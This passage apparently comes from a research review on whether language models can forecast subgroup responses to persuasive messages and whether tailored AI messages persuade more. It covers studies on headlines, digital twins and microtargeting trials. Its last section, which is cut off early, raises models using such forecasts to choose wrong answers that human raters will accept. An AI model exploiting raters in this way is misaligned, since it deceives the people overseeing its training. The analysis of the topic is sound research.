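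If the base model scored well, that would be strong evidence that the skill comes from text prediction. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a base model may continue a survey prompt with more questions instead of an answer, or may not treat the profile as a description of the person answering. Researchers could reduce this problem by training the base model on SocSci210 experiments unrelated to the megastudies until it reliably answers in the right format. This would also teach it some forecasting, but without feedback from raters. If this version ranked the council's leaflets as well as the final chat model did, feedback training would not be necessary for the skill.

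## Forecasting how audiences differ in their response

A within-study correlation shows how well a model ranks the council's leaflets for the whole city. If the council wants to send drivers one leaflet and non-drivers another, it also needs to forecast the audience difference between them. A simulation can supply this forecast if the council simulates the leaflet's effect on each group and subtracts one effect from the other:

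$$\hat{d} = (\bar{y}_{D,1} - \bar{y}_{D,0}) - (\bar{y}_{N,1} - \bar{y}_{N,0})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is an average simulated answer, $D$ and $N$ stand for drivers and non-drivers, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the leaflet.

### Accuracy within each group

A model that forecasts effects well among drivers, and equally well among non-drivers, may still know nothing about how the two differ. Write a message's effects on the two groups as $m + d/2$ and $m - d/2$, where $m$ is the average effect and $d$ is the gap. Suppose that across many messages $m$ has a standard deviation of 5 points, $d$ has one of 2 points, and the two are unrelated. A forecaster who knows every $m$ and always assumes that $d$ is zero then correlates with the true effects in each group at

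$$\frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_d^2/4}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.98$$

A forecaster who knew every gap but no average effect would score only 0.20 in each group, yet this is the forecaster the council needs when deciding who gets which leaflet. High accuracy in every group is therefore almost no evidence of skill at tailoring.

### Subgroups in the 70 survey experiments

In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-4 and found its forecasts about equally accurate for women and men, for Black and white respondents, and for Democrats and Republicans. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, examines bias as one of the method's risks. According to Bickley, it found good accuracy across demographic groups overall, with some differences that favoured white and Republican samples.

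The forecasts of the differences themselves were much worse.

| Groups compared | Raw correlation, forecast and measured differences | Noise-adjusted correlation | Effects that differed significantly between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.01 | 0.17 | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Party | −0.03 | 0.41 | 15.4% |

The adjusted figures for ethnicity and party depend heavily on the adjustment. If the team had only divided by a perfect forecaster's score, the rise from 0.16 to 0.55 would imply that a perfect forecaster scores just 0.29 and that chance produced over 90% of the variation in the measured differences. Division also can't turn −0.03 into 0.41, because it wouldn't change the sign. The adjustment must be more complex, perhaps giving more weight to precisely measured effects. A result that goes from no skill to moderate skill only after a statistical adjustment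 is at best weak evidence of skill.

The last column is the best evidence in the archive that messages affect different groups similarly. If groups responded identically, about 5% of effects would still differ significantly between them at the usual threshold. The shares for gender and ethnicity are barely above that, but party clearly matters more.

However, a small share of significant differences doesn't mean the real differences are small. The working paper's experiments averaged about 1,500 participants. With two conditions and two equal groups, each cell has 375 people, and for a yes-or-no question the difference in a message's effect between groups has a standard error of about 5.2 points. If every message's effect really differed by 5 points between Democrats and Republicans, only about 16% of the differences would be significant, close to the 15.4% observed. The 6.3% for gender would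 fit real differences of about 2 points. The tests for ethnicity are weaker still, because a representative American sample contains far fewer Black than white respondents. With 180 Black and 900 white respondents, the standard error is about 8 points. The archive can rule out huge differences between groups, but not differences large enough to change which leaflet the council should send to whom.

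### Reworded headlines, real readers and simulated ones

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested forecasts of who responds to a message by giving simulated readers the same task as real ones. They took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet, choosing those that a pilot sample of conservatives trusted least. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the headlines to sound less partisan.

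In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Each of 176 Republicans saw all ten headlines, with the original or reworded version of each chosen at random. They rated how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story and how open they were to its perspective. Later, they also rated how biased each one was against conservatives.

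The researchers then built a simulated reader for each participant. The prompt contained the person's age, gender, race and familiarity with each headline's topic, along with their scores for trust in the media, cognitive flexibility (readiness to consider alternatives) and in-group identification (how important being conservative was to them). Each simulated reader saw the same versions as the participant it simulated.

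The second experiment used the same headlines but let o3-mini change the framing. In one headline, a Trump policy described as "a license to discriminate" became one that critics viewed "as permitting discrimination". The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. The table gives the average change from rewording, in points on seven-point scales.

| Judgement of the headline | Words only: people | Words only: o3-mini | New framing: people | New framing: o3-mini |
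|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against own side | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

People in the first experiment saw one version at a time, and none of the effects on them was statistically significant. All of the simulated effects were significant, and the same was true when Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. There was a real difference between the texts, since a separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the reworded one as slightly less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 out of 100.

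The new framing worked on people, so the second experiment can test whether the models predicted who would respond to it. The reframed headlines gained more trust among conservatives (0.37) than among liberals (0.16), and o3-mini correctly forecast a larger gain for conservatives. But it forecast a gap of 0.44 points between the two groups, when the real gap was 0.21. For openness, it forecast a gap of 0.60 and the real gap was 0.17. Its forecast gap was also more than twice the real one for the other two judgements, so a forecast of no difference between the groups would have been closer to the truth on all four. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, which didn't happen.

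The models did even worse at forecasting differences within each party. All six forecast that the new framing would raise trust and openness most among readers who identified strongly with their political side. Five forecast the same pattern for perceived bias, and four for whether the headline told the whole story. Among human readers, strength of identification made no significant difference to any of these judgements.

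Feroz and Kunst call this their most striking result, but it is less decisive than it sounds. In o3-mini's simulation, the gain in trust was only 0.07 points larger for each standard deviation increase in identification. The human estimate for media trust has a standard error of about 0.04 points. If the estimate for identification is about as precise, an experiment of this size would miss a real effect of 0.07 points more often than it would detect it. The six models also come from one company, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among unrelated models would be.

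Media trust provides better evidence that the models misidentify who responds most. Among real readers, the new framing raised trust in the headlines by 0.36 points for those with low trust in the media and by 0.17 for those with high trust. Feroz and Kunst suggest that sceptical readers expect slant and are surprised not to find it. Among o3-mini's simulated conservatives the pattern reversed, with gains of 0.39 points at low media trust and 0.70 at high. The researchers tested this contrast directly among conservatives and found it significant for both trust in the headlines and perceived bias. An editor who followed the simulation would aim the new headlines at conservatives who already trust the media, even though the headlines work least well on them.

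These tests of who responds were exploratory, and the human results for media trust are only moderately strong and rest on ten headlines from one outlet. The experiments also did not measure persuasion on the issues themselves. A conservative who trusts a headline more may not have changed his mind about the policy.

### A difference that follows from what people already believe

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, report a more encouraging case. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two published experiments that told people how many of their compatriots support action on climate change. One had 4,003 American participants and told the treatment group that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Many people underestimate such figures, and the researchers expected the information to change beliefs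 most among those who had guessed lowest. Before collecting the results, they registered a test of whether the simulation would show this pattern.

The simulated effect on beliefs fell as people's prior estimates rose, and a model that didn't respond to the information would have passed the test at most 2.5% of the time. The prompts included each person's answers from before the treatment, which showed who had something to learn. Those answers are a much more direct clue to a person's response than party or gender. The council could get a similar clue by asking residents how many of their neighbours want less traffic in the centre, then send the true figure to those who guess too low.

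The model identified the right people but underestimated how much they would respond: beliefs about what other people think shifted by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.351 among people. Models usually overestimate the response, so a council could not correct for both errors by shrinking every forecast by a fixed factor. Claude recognised the American experiment in all 20 attempts when asked, but it didn't reproduce the 79% figure without a prompt that contained it, so the researchers' check gives some protection against simple recall.

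### How much personal detail adds

A profile with only party, age and gender may have too little detail to distinguish one person from another. Digital twins have far richer profiles, which researchers build from one real person's answers to many questions.

The early results looked very good. A team led by the computer scientist Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would have gotten 68% right. The agents did significantly better than agents given only basic demographic facts, according to The Decoder.

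Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for the same purpose. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, averaging 2.4 hours per person, with 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and other topics. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the team tested.

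Neither result shows how much of the accuracy came from the personal detail. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share an article to views on hiring by algorithm. They gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's length, and the correlation is calculated across people.

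| What the forecast used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model, with nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only the demographic facts both answer 3, while twins with the full record answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins with the full record put the two people in the right order.

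For targeting, ranking people in the right order matters more than accuracy, so the improvement in correlation is the more important result, and it is small. Based on the squared correlations, demographic facts accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers and the full record for about 4%. Even these figures partly overstate the value of the personal information, because the model reached a correlation of 0.08 without any. Participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model's predictions varied with the version.

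Changing the model didn't help much. The best configuration still used GPT-4.1, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reached a correlation of 0.23. A summary one tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Correlations were lower for political questions, and twins of educated, well-off and politically moderate people were more accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with personality questionnaires, where low average error came mostly from models staying close to how people usually score. GPT-4 was only a partial exception.

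A correlation of 0.2 also limits how far twins can replace survey respondents. With the calibration method that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding twins with that correlation to a survey of 500 real respondents improves precision only about as much as surveying 20 more people.

Most councils couldn't collect even this much about residents and would have to rely on records they already hold, such as parking permits and old consultation responses. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research lacks twins built from the mixed records firms already hold, such as loyalty programmes and repeat surveys.

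These figures all concern people's answers, whereas forecasting audience differences requires predicting how much a message changes those answers in each audience. A twin may correctly predict that a driver dislikes the road charge but not which leaflet would soften his view. Li and Ji found the same gap for average effects, where realistic answers went with poor forecasts of an intervention's effect. A direct test would measure how well the approach in each of the table's four rows forecasts differences in a message's effect between audiences.

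### Little to predict, or stereotypes

One explanation for the weak results is that audiences differ little in their response. If a message moves nearly everyone by about the same amount, the measured differences between groups are mostly sampling error, which no forecaster could predict. The small share of significant differences in the 70 experiments fits this explanation. So does much of what Feroz and Kunst found among people, where neither identification nor cognitive flexibility had a consistent influence and the reframed headlines raised trust among liberals as well as conservatives. It would also explain at least part of the low replication rates for interactions in the 156 psychology experiments, since some of the published interactions may have been flukes.

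That explanation can't account for forecasts of large gaps where the real ones were small. A model that accurately captured how alike people's responses are would forecast small gaps, but o3-mini forecast gaps two to three and a half times too wide. This points to the other explanation, that models rely on stereotypes. Text about politics is full of claims about what committed partisans will and won't accept, but contains much less about how an ordinary reader's trust in the media affects her reaction to a headline. Feroz and Kunst suggest that identity is therefore overrepresented in the models' forecasts. In the first experiment, for example, familiarity with the topic was by far the strongest predictor of people's trust in a headline, at 0.87 points per standard deviation, but it barely changed o3-mini's ratings (0.03), even though it was included in the profiles in the prompt.

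Peng and colleagues also see stereotyping in their twins, whose answers were closer to those of the demographics-only version (an average distance of 0.132) than to those of the real people (0.252). This is weaker evidence than it looks. People answer somewhat erratically, so even an excellent twin would be closer to another forecast without that noise than to the person. Stronger evidence of stereotyping is that adding 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002.

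A model can also exaggerate gaps between audiences without stereotyping them, if later training has made its answers too uniform. Suppose a leaflet raises support from 10% to 13% among drivers and from 40% to 45% among non-drivers, a real gap of 2 points. Squaring the odds, as in the earlier example of sharpened answers, turns these effects into about 1 point and 9.3 points, and the gap becomes about 8. The forecast would then imply that the leaflet barely affects drivers, when the only error was overstating how much people within each group agree.

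### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful thing to know is how large the real differences between audiences are. Researchers can measure this without a model by randomly splitting the participants of a large experiment in half, calculating each message's audience difference in both halves, and correlating the two sets. If the two sets don't agree even with very large samples, there is little to predict. If they agree with each other but the model's forecasts match neither, the model is failing to predict real differences.

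The samples would have to be very large. Suppose that the true gap between drivers and non-drivers varies across messages with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,700 people per message, as in the council's trial, the two halves would correlate at only about 0.25, and a perfect forecaster's predictions would correlate at about 0.64 with the full data. With 17,000 per message, the halves would correlate at about 0.77. The experiment would also need many messages, because a correlation based on ten is too uncertain to support a conclusion. A hundred messages at 17,000 people each would take 1.7 million participants.

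Existing archives are a cheaper place to start. The SocSci210 archive from Kolluri and colleagues includes demographic information alongside individual responses, so researchers could apply the split to many experiments at once. Pooling the experiments brings back the problem with across-study correlations, because some topics divide the parties more than others. Researchers would therefore also have to report the correlation within each experiment.

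Studies can also manage with fewer participants by taking several measurements from each person, as Feroz and Kunst did with their ten headlines, because this reduces the noise from differences between people. The method works for ratings of separate headlines, but if a resident reads two leaflets about the road charge, the first could affect their response to the second.

Any such test should include a forecaster who always predicts no difference. Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's forecasts of average effects in the 70 experiments, across 156 comparisons that the original researchers had hypothesised. GPT-4's forecast was statistically equivalent to the human result, within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, in 58 comparisons. A forecast of zero passed the same test in 42 of those. GPT-4 did show skill in the other 16, since a model that ignored the messages would have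 passed in fewer than two comparisons where the zero forecast failed. Audience differences are smaller than average effects, so the zero forecast will be harder to beat. If a model can't beat it, the model's forecasts are no reason for the council to print two leaflets.

Varying the profiles would then show where a model's errors come from. Researchers could have the model forecast the same audience differences from party labels alone, from people's earlier answers without the label, and from both. If removing the label improved the forecasts, the errors would probably come from stereotypes. If the model did no better than the zero forecast with any profile, on differences that the split had shown to be real, it would lack the knowledge altogether, and a longer profile wouldn't supply it.

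## Randomised trials of messages tailored to the reader

A campaign can try to use differences between audiences without explicitly forecasting them. It gives a language model some facts about a reader, asks for a message written for that person, and runs a trial to see whether the message persuades people more than an ordinary one. Several teams have run such trials since 2023, with results ranging from no gain to a large one. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared the tailored messages with and what it counted as persuasion.

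### A fair comparison

A trial that isolates the effect of tailoring needs a tailored group, a generic group and a control group. The same model writes the messages for the first two groups, with the same length, goal and instruction to be as persuasive as possible, but it gets data about each reader only for the tailored group. The control group reads nothing persuasive. The gain from tailoring is the difference between the tailored and generic groups. Comparing the generic group with the control group shows how far the generic message moves people, which puts that gain in proportion. An extra point matters more when the generic message moves people by 2 points than when it moves them by 10.

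The measured gain from tailoring depends heavily on how good the generic message is. In the council's invented city, sending each group its best leaflet moves opinion by 6 points. That is 1 point more than sending everyone the clean-air leaflet, but 3 points more than sending everyone the emptier-roads leaflet.

Some trials make a worse comparison, between matched messages and deliberately mismatched ones. Giving drivers the clean-air leaflet and non-drivers the emptier-roads one moves opinion by only 2 points, so tailoring seems to gain 4 points by comparison. No council would hand out leaflets that way, so the figure doesn't help it decide whether tailoring is worth the effort. A mismatched group is still useful alongside a generic one, because it shows whether the gain comes from the facts about the reader or only from the instruction to tailor.

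### Targeting with measured effects

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues estimated how much a campaign could gain by measuring audience differences instead of guessing them. They used no language model. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News, 2023) describes two phases. In the first, over 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. The researchers then used a machine learning model to work out from the results which advertisement suited which kind of person. In the second phase, over 5,000 participants saw the advertisement picked for them with the model, the one that had done best overall, a random one, or none.

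The second phase matters because picking winners from noisy data makes them look better than they are. Suppose all ten of the council's leaflets were equally good for everybody. With 1,700 readers per leaflet, the luckiest would appear about 1.8 points better than average. Among drivers alone, with half as many readers, the luckiest would appear about 2.6 points better, and the same would happen among non-drivers. Targeting would seem to gain 0.8 points despite having no real benefit. Testing the chosen leaflets in a new experiment removes this bias.

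Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective at changing policy support than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding more characteristics, up to four, did not increase the advantage. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

For choosing among existing advertisements, these figures are close to the best any forecaster could achieve, because the assignments were based on real responses. A language model would have to infer from general knowledge what the researchers learned from 23,000 people. A forecaster could still do somewhat better, because the first phase was noisy and some of its pairings were probably wrong. A language model can also write new messages, which might suit drivers better than any existing advertisement.

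One characteristic was enough in this trial, but the trial may also have been too small to detect any benefit from using more. If 30 advertisements had shared the 23,000 participants, each would have had about 770 viewers. Four yes-or-no characteristics would divide those viewers into 16 types of about 48 people each, and an average over so few people has a standard error of about 7 points. Machine learning can pool similar types, but a campaign would still need a much larger trial to gain any benefit that more personal data might offer.

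### Messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write arguments for individual Americans while they were taking a survey. All 8,587 participants reported seven demographic facts about themselves, such as age, occupation and religion, and three political ones. The researchers then randomly assigned about 10% to read no argument, 16% to read one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal facts, 64% to read one that it wrote using one, three, five, seven or nine of their own facts, and 10% to read one written for somebody with different facts. Each argument was about 200 words long and supported one of four positions. Participants then answered five questions about that position.

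Even the generic prompt told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. The table gives the effects in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Position | Generic argument | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
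| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored arguments moved people 1.4 points less than the generic ones, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the trial can't rule out a gain from tailoring of up to roughly 0.9 points.

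On NATO, GPT-4's generic argument did better than both tailored versions. If the researchers had run only the two tailored groups, they would have found that using the right facts about the reader instead of the wrong ones raised the effect from about 1 point to 5.6, a highly significant difference. They could have mistakenly concluded that GPT-4 was very good at tailoring. On digital privacy, the right and wrong facts produced the same effect, so any effect of tailoring there didn't come from accurate information about the reader.

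More facts didn't reliably help either. Each additional fact went with a gain of 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no single fact was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or over responded better to the tailored arguments than younger people did. But the researchers compared groups on six traits, and if none mattered, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would look significant.

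Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a position may not depend on the reader, or GPT-4 may have a wrong picture of what different groups believe. Feedback training may also have led GPT-4 to treat everyone in a group as holding its most common view, which would make its messages stereotyped or off-putting. The last explanation fits the finding that tuned models understate how much people disagree. Readers of tailored arguments were also 3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think an AI had written them, which is weak evidence for the same explanation. But the trial wasn't designed to distinguish between the three.

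The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against reading the result as proof that generative AI can't improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one style of prompt and expected later experiments to find some advantage.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with different issues. It reports one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. In one condition it wrote a generic message, and in another it tailored the message using the person's answers to questions about age, religion, income, occupation, party and ideology. The remaining participants had a conversation with GPT-4 or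 were in a control condition.

Tailoring made no clear difference in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, who had predicted that the tailored message would persuade people more than the generic one. Almost all the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Each of the two written-message conditions had only about 315 people per experiment, but the researchers measured opinions before and after, which removes much of the noise. They calculate that the design could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points.

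They also examined what GPT-4 had changed. A computer comparison of the full texts showed that the tailored messages formed a cluster separate from the generic ones. But when another model summarised each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries largely overlapped. GPT-4 had therefore mostly kept the same arguments and changed how it presented them. For the council, this would mean sending drivers a clean-air leaflet in drivers' language when the emptier-roads argument would have persuaded them more. A one-sentence summary may hide smaller differences, such as which example a message leads with, but the comparison suggests that these trials tested changes in style more than the choice of argument.

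### Tailoring in conversation

A conversation gives a model more chances to use what it knows about a person. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models. The models tried to persuade them of positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

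The team tried three ways of supplying personal data. The first and simplest added the participant's starting opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by the same information and nine demographic and political facts. The third gave all this data to a reward model that picked the most promising reply at each turn. In the pooled results, the methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

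Tailoring gave a real gain of about 5%, or 0.43 points, which is too small for the trials of single messages to have detected. A design that can detect 1.5 points, like the one Argyle and colleagues used, would need about twelve times as many people to detect 0.43. The null results are therefore compatible with this small positive one. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence had a much larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with a basic request to be persuasive.

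Even without personal data, the model could adapt its replies to what a participant wrote, such as "I can't afford this". The 0.43 points therefore measure only the benefit of having personal data in advance, and the total benefit of adapting to a person could be larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the person, but a conversation also has room for more arguments and holds people's attention for longer.

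*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) is the working paper of a trial that the team published in 2025. Each participant debated a person or GPT-4, with the topic and side assigned at random. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the participant's personal information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between people.

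That figure combines two advantages, because it compares GPT-4 given personal information with a person given none. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds of greater agreement by 21.3%, which was not statistically significant. If 30% of people agreed more after debating another person, these figures would imply 34% after debating GPT-4 and 44% after debating GPT-4 with personal information. The gain from tailoring is the difference between 34% and 44%. The estimate of that gain is based on 150 people in each group and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, is a little under two standard errors from zero.

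GPT-4's information was no richer than in the trials that found no gain, so it can't explain the difference. The use of conversation can't explain it either, because the much larger British experiments also used conversations. The debate format may matter, since participants argued an assigned side in timed rounds and may have conceded more easily on a position that wasn't theirs. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. If the true gain were as small as in the British experiments, a trial of this size would usually miss it, and would find a gain this large only with some luck. People who had the same information about their opponents gained nothing from it, and their opponents moved slightly, but not significantly, away from them.

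### Personality, and ratings in place of attitudes

Trials that tailor messages to personality report gains more often. Salvi and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues found messages personalised by ChatGPT significantly more influential than non-personalised ones across several subjects and psychological profiles. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword political advertisements to suit people's personality traits and found a small but consistent advantage in four studies. They note that small effects can become substantial at scale. In a simulation of 100,000 people, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match between advertisement and personality persuaded 2,490 more people, and moving from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more.

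The simulation uses people's ratings of how persuasive they found an advertisement, on a five-point scale. It counts someone as persuaded when their rating crosses the midpoint, so a change from 2.9 to 3.1 is enough. If ratings follow a bell curve centred near the midpoint, 2,490 extra people persuaded per 100,000 corresponds to a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations, and 11,405 corresponds to about 0.29. The larger figure also compares a matched advertisement with the worst possible one for that reader, which is not a realistic alternative for a council deciding whether to tailor its leaflets.

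Ratings of this kind also failed to identify the best public health messages early in the pandemic. The advantage may still be real. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) compared personality-tailored political advertisements with untailored ones in three studies, with and without pop-up warnings, and the advantage persisted despite the warnings. A trial would need to measure attitudes, and compare tailored advertisements with a strong generic one, to show whether the advantage extends to changing minds.

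In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Tom Stafford argues that people are bad at discounting their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect people unlike themselves. He thinks campaigners therefore probably lose a lot of persuasive effect by choosing the wrong advertisements. If so, a model that ranked a council's ten leaflets slightly better than its staff do could be more useful than one that rewrote each leaflet for each resident.

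Tailoring counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or abusive comments, can have uneven results even when the outcome is ratings. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reply to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. They tested 36 versions of the system, varying whether the model was given the preceding messages in the conversation, whether it was given ten of the user's earlier posts or a summary of twenty, and which texts it was fine-tuned on. Light approaches that combined the conversation with the user's history made replies seem more persuasive to crowdworkers, but several others made them seem worse than generic replies.

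With so many versions to choose from, the best one probably looks somewhat better than it is. Also, crowdworkers judged the replies, but the model had tailored them to the people who wrote the abusive comments. Crowdworkers can tell whether a reply seems fitting, but not whether it will make the commenter think again. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that tested this more directly. In that experiment, replies adapted to the hateful post could increase toxicity, whereas generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

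### Live advertisements and heartbeats

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailored messages in advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write advertisements for four demographic groups. The models adapted the tone and language, added themes relevant to the group, or emphasised different parts of the source material. None of these strategies significantly improved engagement over untailored advertisements, and some reduced it for certain groups. When the team surveyed people about how appealing the advertisements were, the answers did not always match what users did.

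A live test like this is more realistic than a survey but less controlled. Meta's software decides which users see an advertisement, so the audiences for two versions may differ. El Fraihi and colleagues found that, without any targeting instructions, the models' wording could shift delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%. A difference in engagement can therefore come from the text or from who received it. Engagement, like clicks on headlines, also doesn't show that anyone was persuaded.

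In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors and talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the model secretly received summaries of the participant's heart rate and pupil size at each turn. The researchers told participants about the sensing halfway through the session.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole session, people's attitudes shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The average extra shift was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or about 10% of the scale's length. The British experiments found less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Because there were so few participants, the confidence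 interval runs from about 1% to 18% of the scale, so most of the apparent advantage could be luck.

The design also leaves the cause of the shift unclear. When Wei and colleagues switched off the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the chatbot behaved differently. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off, and the conversations with sensing were slightly shorter. A more assertive chatbot might have been more persuasive even without the signals. Giving the model another participant's signals, with the same instructions, would have tested this. If those signals had worked as well as the person's own, the gain would have come from the chatbot's manner.

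### Working back from the gain to the forecast

A tailored message will beat a generic one only if audiences differ in which message suits them, the model has learned how they differ, and it can use this to write better text. The generic message must also leave room for improvement. A trial that finds a small gain doesn't show which of these conditions failed, so it doesn't establish that models can't forecast who will respond to what. Tappin's 70% suggests that audiences differ on at least some issues, but GPT-4's trials covered other issues, on which audiences may have differed less.

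Even a fairly good forecaster would produce only a small gain. Suppose the council knows each leaflet's average effect, and these averages have a standard deviation $\sigma_m$ across its $K$ leaflets. The gap between drivers and non-drivers has a standard deviation $\sigma_d$, and a model forecasts the gaps with a correlation of $r$. If everything follows a bell curve and the averages and gaps are unrelated, choosing a leaflet for each group beats choosing one for everybody by about

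$$G = e_K\left(\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \frac{r^2\sigma_d^2}{4}} - \sigma_m\right)$$

where $e_K$ is how far the best of $K$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten leaflets). With $\sigma_m$ at 1 point and $\sigma_d$ at 2, a perfect forecaster gains 0.64 points. One with a correlation of 0.4, better than GPT-4's raw forecasts of any group difference in the 70 survey experiments, gains 0.12. When $r$ is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. The experiments with 76,977 participants measured the gain from personal data with a standard error of about 0.1 points, so even they could barely have told 0.12 from nothing. Trials of tailored messages are therefore a very insensitive way to test whether a model can forecast audience differences.

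These trials provide even less evidence on whether a model can rank messages for people in general. In most of them, the model wrote one message for each reader, so it never had to choose among competing messages. A gain from tailoring wouldn't be strong evidence of forecasting ability either, because it may not come from matching the message to the reader. Mismatched arguments on digital privacy did as well as matched ones, and a chatbot may become more persuasive just because its instructions make it more direct.

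A better test would keep the messages fixed. Researchers could take advertisements with measured effects on different groups, tell a language model only each viewer's party, and have it choose an advertisement for each viewer. They would score its choices against the measured effects, then compare them with the choices of a machine-learning model trained on the same data and with showing everyone the single best advertisement. The result would show how much of the available gain the language model could capture without a trial. Such data already exist. In *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, a 2024 talk, Tappin described simulating targeted campaigns from hundreds of experiments on real American political advertisements, using the measured differences between subgroups. Replacing those differences with a language model's forecasts would measure the value of the forecasts in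 percentage points.

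## Whether the forecasts are accurate enough to guide exploitation of raters

Raters who score a model's answers are also an audience, so a model might use its forecasts to choose wrong answers that they will accept. How much it would gain depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how soon it would have learned the same thing from the ratings alone.

### The gain from choosing by forecast

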